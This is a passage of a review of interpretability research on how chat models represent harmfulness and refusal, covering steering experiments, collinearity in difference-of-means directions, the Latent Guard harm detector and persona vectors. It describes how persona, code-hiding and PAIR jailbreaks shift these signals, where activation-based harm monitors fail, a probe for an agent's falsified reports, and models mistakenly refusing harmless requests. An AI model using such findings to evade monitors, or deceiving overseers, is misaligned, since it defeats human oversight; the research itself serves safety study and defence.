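The evidence is causal because the researchers changed only the activations, not the text, so a changed answer must come from the added vector. Adding either direction to a harmless instruction should have produced "Certainly" if both represented harmfulness, or "No" if both only made negative words more likely. The harmfulness direction leads to refusals in ordinary requests and to "Certainly" in this test. A change in how the model judges the request explains both effects, while no single preference for certain words does.

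The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. A harmless instruction already gets the answer "No", so if the answer stays "No" after steering, the vector may have had no effect. The third row of the table is more informative, because subtracting the refusal direction moved the answer towards the affirmative word without making the instruction any more harmful. This suggests that the direction acts on the type of reply.

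One reader objected that "No" isn't a refusal in this test, because a model that refuses declines to answer, whereas "No" answers the question, and correctly if the instruction is harmless. The test's "refusal rate" is in fact just the rate of "No", which counts against the idea that this direction represents a decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the direction as carrying surface-level refusal signals. The separation from harmfulness holds whatever the rate is called, because the vector didn't make the model call harmless instructions harmful.

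A more serious problem is that the researchers added the two directions to different sets of tokens, so the opposite answers could come partly from where they added the vectors. A complete design would test both directions on both sets. For Qwen2, they did compare the two on the tokens before the question, where only the harmfulness direction had a clear effect. A test of the harmfulness direction on all tokens is missing.

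Even in the matched comparison, Zhao and colleagues added each difference in means at its original length, so one may have pushed the model harder than the other. Reblitz-Richardson's version of the test shows that length matters. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies and 23% of Llama-3.1 8B's. In a second run on the Llama model, with vectors of equal length and a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards the harmless answer. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on the Qwen2.5 result.

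Zhao and colleagues also chose the wording of the question separately for each model, because these small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original instruction. They report consistent results for several wordings in Qwen2 and for one wording in Llama-3.

In one variation of the test, the researchers fitted directions at each of the neighbouring tokens and added them before the question. The direction from the last instruction token shifted the most answers to "Certainly" in both Qwen2 and Llama-3. In another, they subtracted the direction for one risk category at a time from harmful instructions about hate, harassment and violence. The directions for that same category and for adult content both produced "No" in 100% of cases, compared with 32% for political campaigning and an average of 52% over all categories. A single harmfulness direction therefore covers some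 kinds of harm much better than others.

### Which harmful instructions counted as accepted

The result for accepted harmful instructions depends on how Zhao and colleagues decided that the model had accepted them. In the main text, they state that acceptance refers to the model's behaviour with its normal template unless they say otherwise. In their data appendix, however, they describe looking for accepted instructions at "the respective token positions", and add that accepted harmful examples are easier to find at the last instruction token because models refuse less when the prompt stops there. It is therefore unclear whether the group of accepted instructions was the same at both positions.

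The choice of prompt used for labelling could make a large difference. Of every 100 AdvBench requests, Llama-3 accepted about 41 without the closing template tokens and 4 with them, so it normally refuses at least 37 of the 41, or 90%. The share is at least 89% for Qwen2 and 100% for Llama-2. Because of causal attention, the activation at the last instruction token is the same whether or not the template follows. If the researchers used labels from the shortened prompt, most AdvBench requests in the "accepted" group were ones the model normally refuses, and their activations at that token would fall near the refused-harmful centre whatever the token represents.

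Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, read the appendix this way and reproduced the shortened prompts on 18 models. Most of the drop in refusals came from incoherent replies, because removing the template also removes the marker that starts the assistant's turn. For Llama-3 8B, the accepted harmful group grew from 39 to 226 items, but the share that actually complied fell from 88% to 10%. An example that Zhao and colleagues print for Llama-2 is consistent with this. Without the closing tokens, the model answered a request for a tutorial on manipulating people with a cheerful introduction to magic tricks, which counts as accepted because it contains no refusal phrase.

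The sources of the instructions are also a problem. The refused-harmful centre and some of the accepted harmful instructions came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The refused harmless instructions all came from XSTest, which also supplied part of the accepted-harmless centre. Each mismatched group therefore shares a source, and probably a style, with the centre that matches its content. XSTest instructions often end in a question mark, whereas AdvBench requests are usually commands. This difference alone could produce the same pattern in the score at the last instruction token as harmfulness would. Style can't explain why both groups change sides at the final prompt token, so the evidence for refusal there is stronger than the evidence for harmfulness at the last instruction token.

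A fine-tuning experiment avoids the labelling problem. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, until the models began to accept harmful instructions outside the training set. The scores of these instructions at the last instruction token hardly changed, so they don't just follow the model's behaviour. Activations at the final prompt token don't follow behaviour perfectly either. After fine-tuning, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations there between harmful instructions that the model now accepted and harmless ones. Adding this difference to harmless prompts still caused many refusals, so the refusal signal remained in the activations of requests that the model no longer refused.

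### Controlled tests on more and larger models

Zhao and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and warn that it may not generalise beyond models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three 2026 studies tested parts of the finding on larger models.

Mishra and colleagues tested 15 models of up to 32 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2. They kept the full template in place for every reply they labelled. For each model, they built the reference centres from 100 harmful requests it refused and 100 harmless ones it answered, and averaged the cluster score over all layers. They then scored 1,048 new prompts and checked whether the score followed the model's own refusals.

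Requests that look dangerous tend to get both a high score and a refusal, so Mishra and colleagues compared prompts that the same share of the other models refused. In 59% of pairs of harmful prompts, the one the model refused scored higher at the last instruction token than the one it answered, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At the final prompt token, the figure was 76%. For harmless prompts, the figures were 62% and 80%.

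Their main test uses disagreements between models. Take two models, A and B, and only the prompts that one of them refused and the other answered. Let π(A) be the chance that A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. The test statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores measure the same property of the text, a higher π for one model means a lower π for the other. If π(A) is 0.7, for example, π(B) must be 0.3, and Π is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, both values can be 0.7, and Π is 0.4. The median Π over pairs of models was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the final prompt token. For comparison, the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal gave 0.45.

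These results support the difference between the two positions, using better labels and larger models than the original work. They also show that what a score tracks depends on the layer as well as the position. In the first 40% of the layers, scores at the final prompt token were as independent of the model's decision as scores at the last instruction token. They became linked to refusal only in later layers.

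The test relies on models that refuse different prompts, and even closely related models differ in what they refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave existing 1-billion-parameter models the same safety training, then measured how often each complied with 3,212 prompts designed to get around its refusals. The compliance rates correlated at 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. Which harmful prompts a model accepts therefore depends partly on its particular training run, so results for three models may not hold exactly even for retrained versions of them.

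Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families and extended their analysis to Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They scored each layer higher when the two directions were further apart and each more closely matched its counterpart in the response. The score curves for the 8B and 70B Llama models overlapped when plotted against relative depth. The researchers fitted both directions on the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at different tokens, with no groups in which harmfulness and refusal were mismatched. Their results therefore show that the two tokens give different directions in large models, but not which direction tracks harmfulness and which tracks refusal.

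Their analysis of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, only partly fits the two-position account. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1 8B, successful prompts that gave the model a rule-breaking persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, as the account predicts. Prompts that hid the request in computer code scored low on both. Prompts from PAIR, a method that rewrites a request until the model complies, scored low on harmfulness but high on refusal. These prompts succeeded, so a high refusal score at the end of the prompt didn't mean the model would refuse. In the original study, persuasive rewording could also turn the harmfulness score negative, whereas other jailbreaks mostly lowered the refusal score.

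### The cluster score as a harm detector

If the last instruction token reflects harmfulness even when the model complies, its score could identify harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on this idea. It averages the cluster score at the last instruction token over all layers and flags an instruction if the average is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. Latent Guard identified 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. It identified 53.5% of the jailbreaks that used a fixed template, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard.

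It did worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions caught 34.0% and 31.7% of unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard caught 47.2%. Both versions also wrongly flagged more safe prompts than Llama Guard did. The Llama-2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe prompts but also flagged about 65% of the safe ones. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of sexual content, while Llama Guard caught 92.4%.

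Zhao and colleagues blame the narrow range of their 200 reference examples, which fits their finding that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories. When they added about 50 examples of sexual content, detection in that category rose to 94.1%. These moderation figures cover only unsafe text, so they don't measure how many harmless texts the improved detector would flag. The Llama-2 version's good results on the same dataset could also come from flagging too many texts.

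Mishra and colleagues made the test harder by rewording 2,248 harmful and harmless requests so that the harmful ones looked harmless and vice versa. At the last instruction token, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.75 and scored higher than Latent Guard in every model. That classifier was trained on 2,000 examples per class, but Latent Guard reached only 0.65 with the same number. Moving Latent Guard to the final prompt token raised its AUROC to 0.78. The score there follows refusal, but refusal is a good indicator of harm in a well-trained model.

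They also set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The model refused 32% of harmful prompts, while Latent Guard flagged 23% at the last instruction token and 44% at the final prompt token. Part of the gain at the final prompt token comes from counting refusals with a list of refusal phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful prompts that the models had "answered" by this count, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals worded differently from the list.

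A harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay shows how the two positions fail differently. Llama-3 8B answered the request, but its score at the last instruction token flagged it because of the word "murder". Gemma-3 12B refused the request, and only its score at the final prompt token flagged it, matching the mistaken refusal.

The separation could also help explain why a model's safety training fails. If a model complies with a harmful request in an unusual encoding, the harmfulness signal may be missing, or it may be present but unused, and the two cases need different fixes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) is a study of encoded prompts in which the researchers tried to distinguish these cases with a probe transferred from other prompts. They withdrew that analysis because the probe was unreliable, and they report only the models' behaviour.

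## When harmfulness and refusal merge into one direction

Zhao and colleagues could tell harmfulness from refusal only because they had some harmful requests that the model answered and some harmless ones that it refused. In the usual contrast set, the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction fitted on that set mixes the two concepts in unknown proportions.

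### One difference in means, two effects

Suppose the average activation of a group of prompts, at one layer and position, is a sum of up to three parts. Every group has a baseline b. Harmful requests add a harmfulness effect h, and requests that the model refuses add a refusal effect r. (Earlier, r stood for the whole difference in means. That vector is called d here.) Accepted harmless prompts then average b, accepted harmful ones b + h, refused harmless ones b + r, and refused harmful ones b + h + r. The usual difference in means compares the last group with the first:

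d = (b + h + r) − b = h + r

In the two-dimensional example below, h and r are perpendicular at both tokens, but h is longer at the last instruction token and r is longer at the final prompt token. The scores are dot products with d, measured from the baseline.

| | Last instruction token | Final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness effect h | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Refusal effect r | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
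| Fitted direction d | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Score, accepted harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Score, accepted harmful | 9 | 1 |
| Score, refused harmless | 1 | 16 |
| Score, refused harmful | 10 | 17 |
| Threshold halfway between refused harmful and accepted harmless | 5 | 8.5 |

The accepted harmful prompt is above the threshold at the last instruction token and below it at the final prompt token, and the refused harmless prompt does the reverse. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern, but both tokens in the example carry both signals. When h and r are at right angles, the accepted harmful group scores ‖h‖², the refused harmless group scores ‖r‖², and the threshold is half their sum. The group with the longer effect is therefore always above the threshold, and the other is below it. If the groups change sides between two positions, a different effect is longer at each position, but both effects may still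 be present at both.

The cosine between the two fitted directions is 7 / (√10 × √17) = 0.54, although h and r are orthogonal. If h and r were equally long at each token, the cosine would be 1. The cosine measures how similar the two mixtures are, not whether harmfulness and refusal are separate.

### Why the labels can't separate the effects

If every harmful prompt is refused and every harmless one accepted, any h and r that add up to d fit the data equally well. In the example, h = (3, 1) with r = (0, 0) fits the two matched groups as well as the true values do. Statisticians call this collinearity, which means that two explanatory variables always change together, so the data determine only their combined effect.

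A few prompts where harmfulness and refusal disagree barely help separate the two directions. Suppose the model refuses 96 of 100 harmful prompts (Llama-3 8B's rate on AdvBench) and 2 of 100 harmless ones. Harmful minus harmless gives h + 0.94r, and refused minus accepted, computed on the same prompts, gives 0.94h + r. With the example's values for the final prompt token, the cosine between these two directions is above 0.999, so calling one a harmfulness direction and the other a refusal direction makes no practical difference.

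Papers often label a direction "harmfulness" or "refusal" without testing which one it represents. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts 450 AdvBench prompts with 450 Alpaca prompts at the last token and calls the resulting direction the refusal direction.

Filtering the prompts by behaviour makes the problem worse. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) contrasts harmful prompts that the model refused with benign ones that it answered. This guarantees that the two groups differ in behaviour, but it also removes the harmful prompts that the model answered and the benign ones that it refused. The researchers then looked for the layer with the widest gap between the two groups' average scores, and found peaks at layers 11 and 17. For a direction of length 1, that gap is the length of h + r, so the search finds the layer where the sum is longest, whichever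 effect contributes more. Steering against the direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%. The 32% of harmful prompts that the model had answered could have served as a comparison group with harmfulness held constant.

A regression on both labels can separate the effects if the labels differ on some prompts, but the correlation ρ between the labels multiplies the variance of its estimates by 1 / (1 − ρ²). For the 200 prompts above, ρ is 0.94 and the factor is 8.6, so a researcher would need about 8.6 times as many prompts as with four equal groups to get equally precise estimates. The part of XSTest used in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is a better source, with 161 refused harmful, 194 accepted harmless, 32 accepted harmful and 32 refused harmless prompts. Its ρ is about 0.69 and its factor is 1.9.

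### Comparisons that isolate one effect

Holding one label constant isolates the effect of the other. The last column of the table adds an interaction g, a component present only when a request is both harmful and refused.

| Comparison | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − accepted harmless | h + r | h + r + g |
| Refused harmful − accepted harmful | r | r + g |
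| Refused harmless − accepted harmless | r | r |
| Accepted harmful − accepted harmless | h | h |
| Refused harmful − refused harmless | h | h + g |

Every comparison except the first needs one of the rare groups. Safety training makes these groups rarer because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

The exceptions are also unusual prompts. Harmful requests that a model answers may be milder than those it refuses. If the answered requests carry only 60% of h in the example, subtracting them from the refused ones at the last instruction token gives r + 0.4h = (1.2, 1), whose cosine with the true r is only 0.64. Collecting more prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

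Zhao and colleagues cite work by Siu and colleagues that fitted a direction at the end of the prompt from the difference between refused harmful and refused harmless prompts. This direction didn't elicit refusal effectively. In the additive model it is h, so the result suggests that h has little influence on refusal when read there. Zhao and colleagues also cite studies that could separate accepted harmful prompts from accepted harmless ones in deeper layers, so some harmfulness signal remains when the model doesn't refuse.

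Refusals unrelated to harm can also fill the missing group. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals on safety grounds with refusals due to missing knowledge, using 213 matched sets of four prompts and reading six models at the final prompt token. At every layer, the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than their control prompts were. The researchers conclude that a shared prompt template can't explain what the two kinds have in common. The result also shows that any refusal effect they share is too weak to outweigh their differences.

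Mixing different reasons for refusal in one contrast set also reduces the collinearity. Four of the 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* don't involve harmful content. With equal numbers of each kind, the additive model gives a direction of about 0.64h + r. Removing a mixed direction flipped between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in three models. In Gemma-2 9B, no direction from a single kind of refusal flipped more than 14.1%. But the test prompts came from the same 11 kinds, so the mixed direction would have an advantage even if it didn't isolate refusal any better.

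### Evidence for an interaction

If harmfulness and refusal don't interact, the refusal effect should be the same vector for harmful and harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the two vectors in Gemma-2 9B at layer 20 and position −2. (It describes this token as the one immediately before the response, which would normally be position −1, so the exact token is uncertain.) The refused-minus-accepted directions for harmful and harmless prompts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28.

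Sampling error can't easily explain a cosine as low as 0.28. When the researchers split the data in half and fitted each direction twice, the two versions had a cosine of 0.86 for harmful prompts and 0.77 for harmless ones. If the underlying vectors were identical, the cosine between the fitted directions should be roughly √(0.86 × 0.77) = 0.81. Taken at face value, 0.28 means that g is at least 96% as long as r, because adding a shorter vector to r couldn't turn it that far.

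The usual direction, refused harmful prompts minus accepted harmless ones, had a cosine of 0.47 with the refusal direction for harmful prompts and 0.10 with that for harmless prompts. In the worked example, its cosine with r at the final prompt token is 0.97. So at this layer and position in Gemma, the usual direction mostly fails to capture how the model refuses a harmless request.

This may not be a true interaction, because the refused harmless prompts differ in topic from the refused harmful ones, and a topic difference would look the same in these averages. The values also depend on the data. When the researchers fitted the usual direction on XSTest, its cosine with the harmless-refusal direction was 0.39. They had few refused harmless prompts there, reporting 32 in one place and 23 in another.

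A direction can cause refusals without isolating refusal from harmfulness, so steering alone can't show that the two have been separated. When the researchers steered Gemma with each of the 11 refusal directions at high strength, every direction made the model refuse about 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts, although typical cosines between the directions were only 0.4 to 0.6.

### Switching off refusal inside the model

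Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, change the model instead of searching for the rare harmful prompts it accepts. They identify the attention heads that matter most for refusal and mask them (switch them off). They then record activations for harmful and harmless prompts with the heads on and off. The activations for harmful prompts with the heads off stand in for those of accepted harmful prompts.

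They assume that a harmful prompt's activation is a sum of general language processing, harmfulness, refusal and an artefact caused by the prompt's structure, and that masking removes the last two. In terms of averages, their harmfulness and refusal axes are

v_H = masked harmful − masked harmless

v_R = (normal harmful − masked harmful) − (normal harmless − masked harmless)

The second formula is a double difference. The first bracket contains refusal plus the artefact, and the second contains only the artefact, so subtracting the second from the first leaves refusal. In practice, each axis is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to tell the relevant groups apart, using 40 training prompts from each dataset.

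Across Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal axes rises from about −0.9 in early layers to nearly zero, the level of random vectors, in deep layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognising harm and refusing are linked like a reflex in early layers but become independent later, so a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it.

The early negative values may partly be a product of the method. Rearranging the double difference gives

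v_R = (normal harmful − normal harmless) − (masked harmful − masked harmless) = d − v_H

The refusal axis v_R is therefore the usual difference in means d minus the harmfulness axis v_H, so anything in v_H that is missing from d enters v_R with the opposite sign. Suppose that in an early layer d = (1, 0.5), and masking widens the gap between harmful and harmless prompts so that v_H = (2, 0). Then v_R = (−1, 0.5), and its cosine with v_H is −0.89, even though no mechanism sets refusal against harmfulness. Errors that affect only the masked activations also make the cosine more negative, and such errors are possible with 40 prompts per dataset in a space of thousands of dimensions.

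The deep layers are also ambiguous, because a cosine near zero could come from either two separate signals or a poorly estimated axis. Wu and colleagues describe the refusal signal in these layers as statistically indistinguishable from noise.

Masking may also not fully remove refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. If switching off heads activates such features, the masked activations still contain some refusal, and v_H again mixes harmfulness with refusal.

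### Where the signals join or part

For Llama-3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues and Chua and colleagues both found that the two directions are nearly orthogonal in late layers. In earlier layers, Wu and colleagues found negative cosines, while Chua and colleagues found that similarity peaked around layer 12. The additive model can explain much of this difference, because neither comparison cleanly measures the angle between h and r. Chua and colleagues compared d at one token with d at another, and two mixtures of the same effects tend to have a positive cosine. Wu and colleagues compared v_H with a vector from which v_H had been subtracted, which lowers the cosine.

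Chua and colleagues report conflicting results for Qwen2.5 7B. In one analysis, they find cosines of 0.05 to 0.17 between the two directions in most layers, with no peak in the middle of the network like Llama's and a sharper rise at layer 28. They call the directions clearly separate. But in their comparison of five model families, they describe Qwen and Mistral as having the most entangled prompt directions, and Llama and Gemma as having the cleanest. The choice of layer doesn't obviously explain the conflict, because their selection rule picks layers 21 to 24 for Qwen, where the first analysis also found low cosines.

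The overlap also differs between other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson's harmfulness direction was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, and the harmful and harmless averages were about five standard deviations apart along it. In AI2's OLMo-3, the harmfulness direction overlapped much more with a subspace fitted to moral judgements, and refusal drew on that overlap. A monitor for refusal alone would therefore probably miss more of the harmfulness signal in GPT-OSS-20B than in OLMo-3.

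Zhao and colleagues saw an early refusal signal at the final prompt token in Llama-3 and Qwen2, which also conflicts with the later signal that Mishra and colleagues measured. Alarming words in Zhao and colleagues' refused harmless prompts may have given those prompts a high score in early layers, before the model had determined its reply.

Training can bring the harmfulness and refusal directions together. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that a harmful prompt scores high on harmfulness at the last instruction token and high on refusal at a template token, while a harmless prompt scores high on neither. In Llama-3.1 8B, they applied this to layers 25 to 28. The cosine between the directions rose most at layer 27 and stayed high in layers 29 to 31, while earlier layers hardly changed. In Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of PAIR jailbreaks fell from 74.8% to 14.0%. Zhao and colleagues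 fine-tuned models to comply, which left the harmfulness scores almost unchanged. An angle measured before training may therefore not hold afterwards, and the effect depends on what the training rewards.

### Sparse features and right angles

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts without first choosing two groups. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses one to study two chat models. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as a possible separation between harmfulness features and refusal features, with the harmfulness features often responding to dangerous trigger words in the prompt. Such features would be active at the trigger words, which fits the idea that harmfulness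 is easier to read before the template begins.

The autoencoder is trained without the labels, but collinearity returns when researchers use labels to select features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ranks features by how much more often they are active for refused harmful prompts than for accepted harmless ones. A feature that tracked only harmfulness would also rank high. A language model wrote descriptions of the features from the prompts that activated them most, and it described several of the widely shared "refusal" features with terms such as harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation.

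The same analysis found that about 880 of the 16,384 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds of refusal. This suggests that refusals with different causes share some internal mechanisms. But the overlap is partly a result of the method. Ten of the 11 contrasts used the same pool of harmless prompts, and all 11 lists together contained only about 1,200 different features.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient-based optimisation to find directions that control refusal and compares them with the difference in means. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the optimised directions gave an equal or better balance between refusing harmful Sorry-Bench requests and answering harmless XSTest ones at every strength tested. One possible explanation is that the difference in means includes a harmfulness component that isn't needed to control refusal, but the optimised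 directions could also be better for other reasons.

The study also shows that two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing an optimised refusal direction that was orthogonal to the difference in means greatly changed the cosine between the difference in means and the activations at the last token. A change along one direction in an early layer can alter the activations along the other in later layers, because each layer computes its output from the whole activation. The low cosines between harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2 and in the deep layers of other models therefore don't establish that the model uses the two signals independently. Testing that requires changing one and measuring the other.

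## Reading from the model's response

Unlike activations at the prompt tokens discussed so far, an activation from the response also reflects the reply up to that point. At "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris", for example, a score may reflect how the model processed the request, or only what the reply contains.

If a hostility score is the sum of one contribution from the prompt and one from the text of the reply, a model with a hostile system prompt that replies politely might score 2 + 0 = 2. The same model with no system prompt might score 0 + 5 = 5 on a hostile reply that a person pasted in, even though the model didn't generate it. Researchers can insert replies like this because a model processes whatever text follows the assistant header, regardless of who wrote it.

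*AgentDecept* (2026) takes records of Google's Gemini acting as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and replays them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe for falsification trained on GLM's activations reached an AUROC of 0.979. The probe therefore reads how GLM processes the finished text, not Gemini's state before writing it. That can still be useful to a monitor, but the probe would perform less well in practice than the AUROC suggests. With a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and with one that flags 1%, it caught 18.9%.

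### The first response token

The first response token can be a strong clue to whether a request is harmful. According to *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue systems, Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first token is "Here", at 0.26. A rule that flags every reply beginning with "I" would catch about 95% of the harmful requests without using any activations. A direction fitted at this token includes the difference between "I" and other opening words from the embedding layer onwards, whereas the template tokens are the same in every prompt.

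Reading from the first response token also helps when the model samples its replies. If "I" has a probability of 0.6 and "Here" 0.4, the activation at the final prompt token is the same whichever word is sampled, but the activation at the first response token depends on which reply the user gets. It still can't show whether the reply changes course later.

In reasoning models, the first response token opens a chain of thought, so its activation comes long before the answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested on four models, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, whether this activation predicts a final refusal. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the first token of the chain of thought. Four safety classifiers voted on whether the final answer was a refusal. The researchers report AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95, and of 0.90 to 0.97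 with harmful and benign prompts pooled.

They also trained a classifier on the first word alone. Its pooled AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 in three models and 0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B, so the first word doesn't explain the result. For OLMo-3 the value was exactly 0.500 with no spread, as it would be if every chain of thought began with the same word. In that case the first response token works like one more template token. This control rules out only the opening word as an explanation. A classifier trained on the user's request would be a stronger baseline, especially in the pooled data, where recognising harmful requests already helps to predict refusals.

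The signal for refusal was present before the response began. Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the input, excluding the template tokens, and the probes were weak over most of the text but much better near its end. The early reading predicts the outcome because the model's reasoning rarely changes it. The researchers cut chains of thought at 20% of their length, sampled eight answers from each cut, and measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2, and a 95% share of refusals would give 0.19. If a model's reasoning changed its decision more often, the outcome would be harder to predict from the end of the input.

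### Persona vectors and the mean over the response

A trait such as sycophancy may not show in the first word, so researchers usually fit trait directions on the whole response. The standard method comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, who studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They extract a vector in four steps:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and a set of questions likely to bring the trait out.
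2. The chat model answers 20 of the questions under each system prompt.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers keep only the answers that match their system prompt.
4. They average the activations over all response tokens of each answer, then take the difference in means between the trait-expressing and the trait-suppressing answers.

The third step matters because a model may ignore its system prompt. Without the filter, some answers in the "evil" group would be ordinary helpful ones, and the difference in means would shrink. The filter also means that the method can't produce a vector until the model can write text that shows the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to early versions of OLMo-3 7B and found the first usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining.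 They note that the traits may have been represented before the model was fluent enough to express them. A method that reads only prompt tokens wouldn't have this limit.

An appendix to *Persona Vectors* compares vectors taken from the final prompt token, the average over the prompt tokens and the average over the response tokens. The response average steered the model most effectively. This is plausible because the prompts differ mainly in their instructions, while the filtered responses differ in what the model did. But the comparison measured steering, which acts while the model is writing, so it doesn't show that the response average is the best vector for reading a trait.

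Later studies also use the response average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses it for 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it for 240.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how strongly a response would express a trait before the model wrote it. They projected the activation at the final prompt token onto the response-fitted vector and compared the result with the judge's score for the answer that followed. Across system prompts that ranged from strongly discouraging the trait to strongly encouraging it, the projection correlated with trait expression at 0.75 to 0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between types of system prompt, and the correlations were weaker within a single type.

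A simple calculation shows how the two figures can differ so much. Suppose the system prompt accounts for 80% of the variance in both the projection and the trait score, and that the averages for the different prompts line up perfectly. If ρ is the correlation between answers under the same system prompt, the overall correlation is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ρ

With ρ = 0, the overall correlation is still 0.8, even though the projection can't predict anything about an individual answer. A company that runs a chatbot with one fixed system prompt needs the correlation within that prompt. Chen and colleagues accordingly say their method suits clear shifts caused by prompts and is less reliable for subtle ones.

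*Neural Transparency* (2025), which shows users a chatbot's likely personality from its system prompt, has a similar limit. Its researchers had a model write five system prompts for each of five levels of a trait, and the persona scores rose with the level, though only weakly for hallucination. This again compares prompts with each other, and it checks the scores against the level the prompt writer intended, which is further removed from how the chatbot behaves.

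### Persona and task at the start of the reply

A response contains the effects of both a persona and a task, so a persona score can change when only the task does. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, measured how the two combine, with prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". For each combination, Xu ran four prompts: a neutral one (BB), one with only the persona (XB), one with only the task (BY) and one with both (XY). With h as the activation at a given layer and token, the effects are

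Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB

The interaction is Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y. It plays the same role as g in the earlier model of harmfulness and refusal.

Xu measured these effects at the last prompt token and the first two generated tokens. For the generated tokens, Xu appended the same words, taken from the reply to XY, to all four prompts, so the effects there can't come from differences in the reply's text. In Gemma-2 2B at layer 14, the cosine between Δ_XY and Δ_X + Δ_Y was 0.87 at the last prompt token, 0.94 at the first generated token and 0.90 at the second.

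Xu then replaced the real activation with the sum h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y and measured how far the predictions for the next ten tokens moved, using the KL divergence:

| Layer of Gemma-2 2B | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |

Simple addition works well in early and middle layers, and at the generated tokens it keeps working into later layers. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gave a similar pattern. Xu tested only these three tokens in this way, so the results don't show that addition fails at others. Xu also notes that earlier positions in the user's turn can give low values, though with less stable geometry.

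A low divergence may also mean that the replaced activation matters little. The persona text was still in the prompt, and later tokens could attend to it. Xu counted how many of 24 replies contained words typical of the persona and found 16 with no change, 14 with the sum in place of the real activation, and 15 with the persona effect subtracted altogether. The count fell to 1 only when the persona text was removed. In a prompt without the persona text, inserting the sum lowered the divergence from the real persona's reply only from 3.05 to 2.84, and inserting the true activation lowered it only to 2.64. The persona affects a long reply mostly through attention to the prompt, so a score read at the start of the reply can detect a persona even if the activation there doesn't control it.

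### The token that holds the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines the exact answer tokens in a response to a factual question as the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". A second language model finds these tokens in each response.

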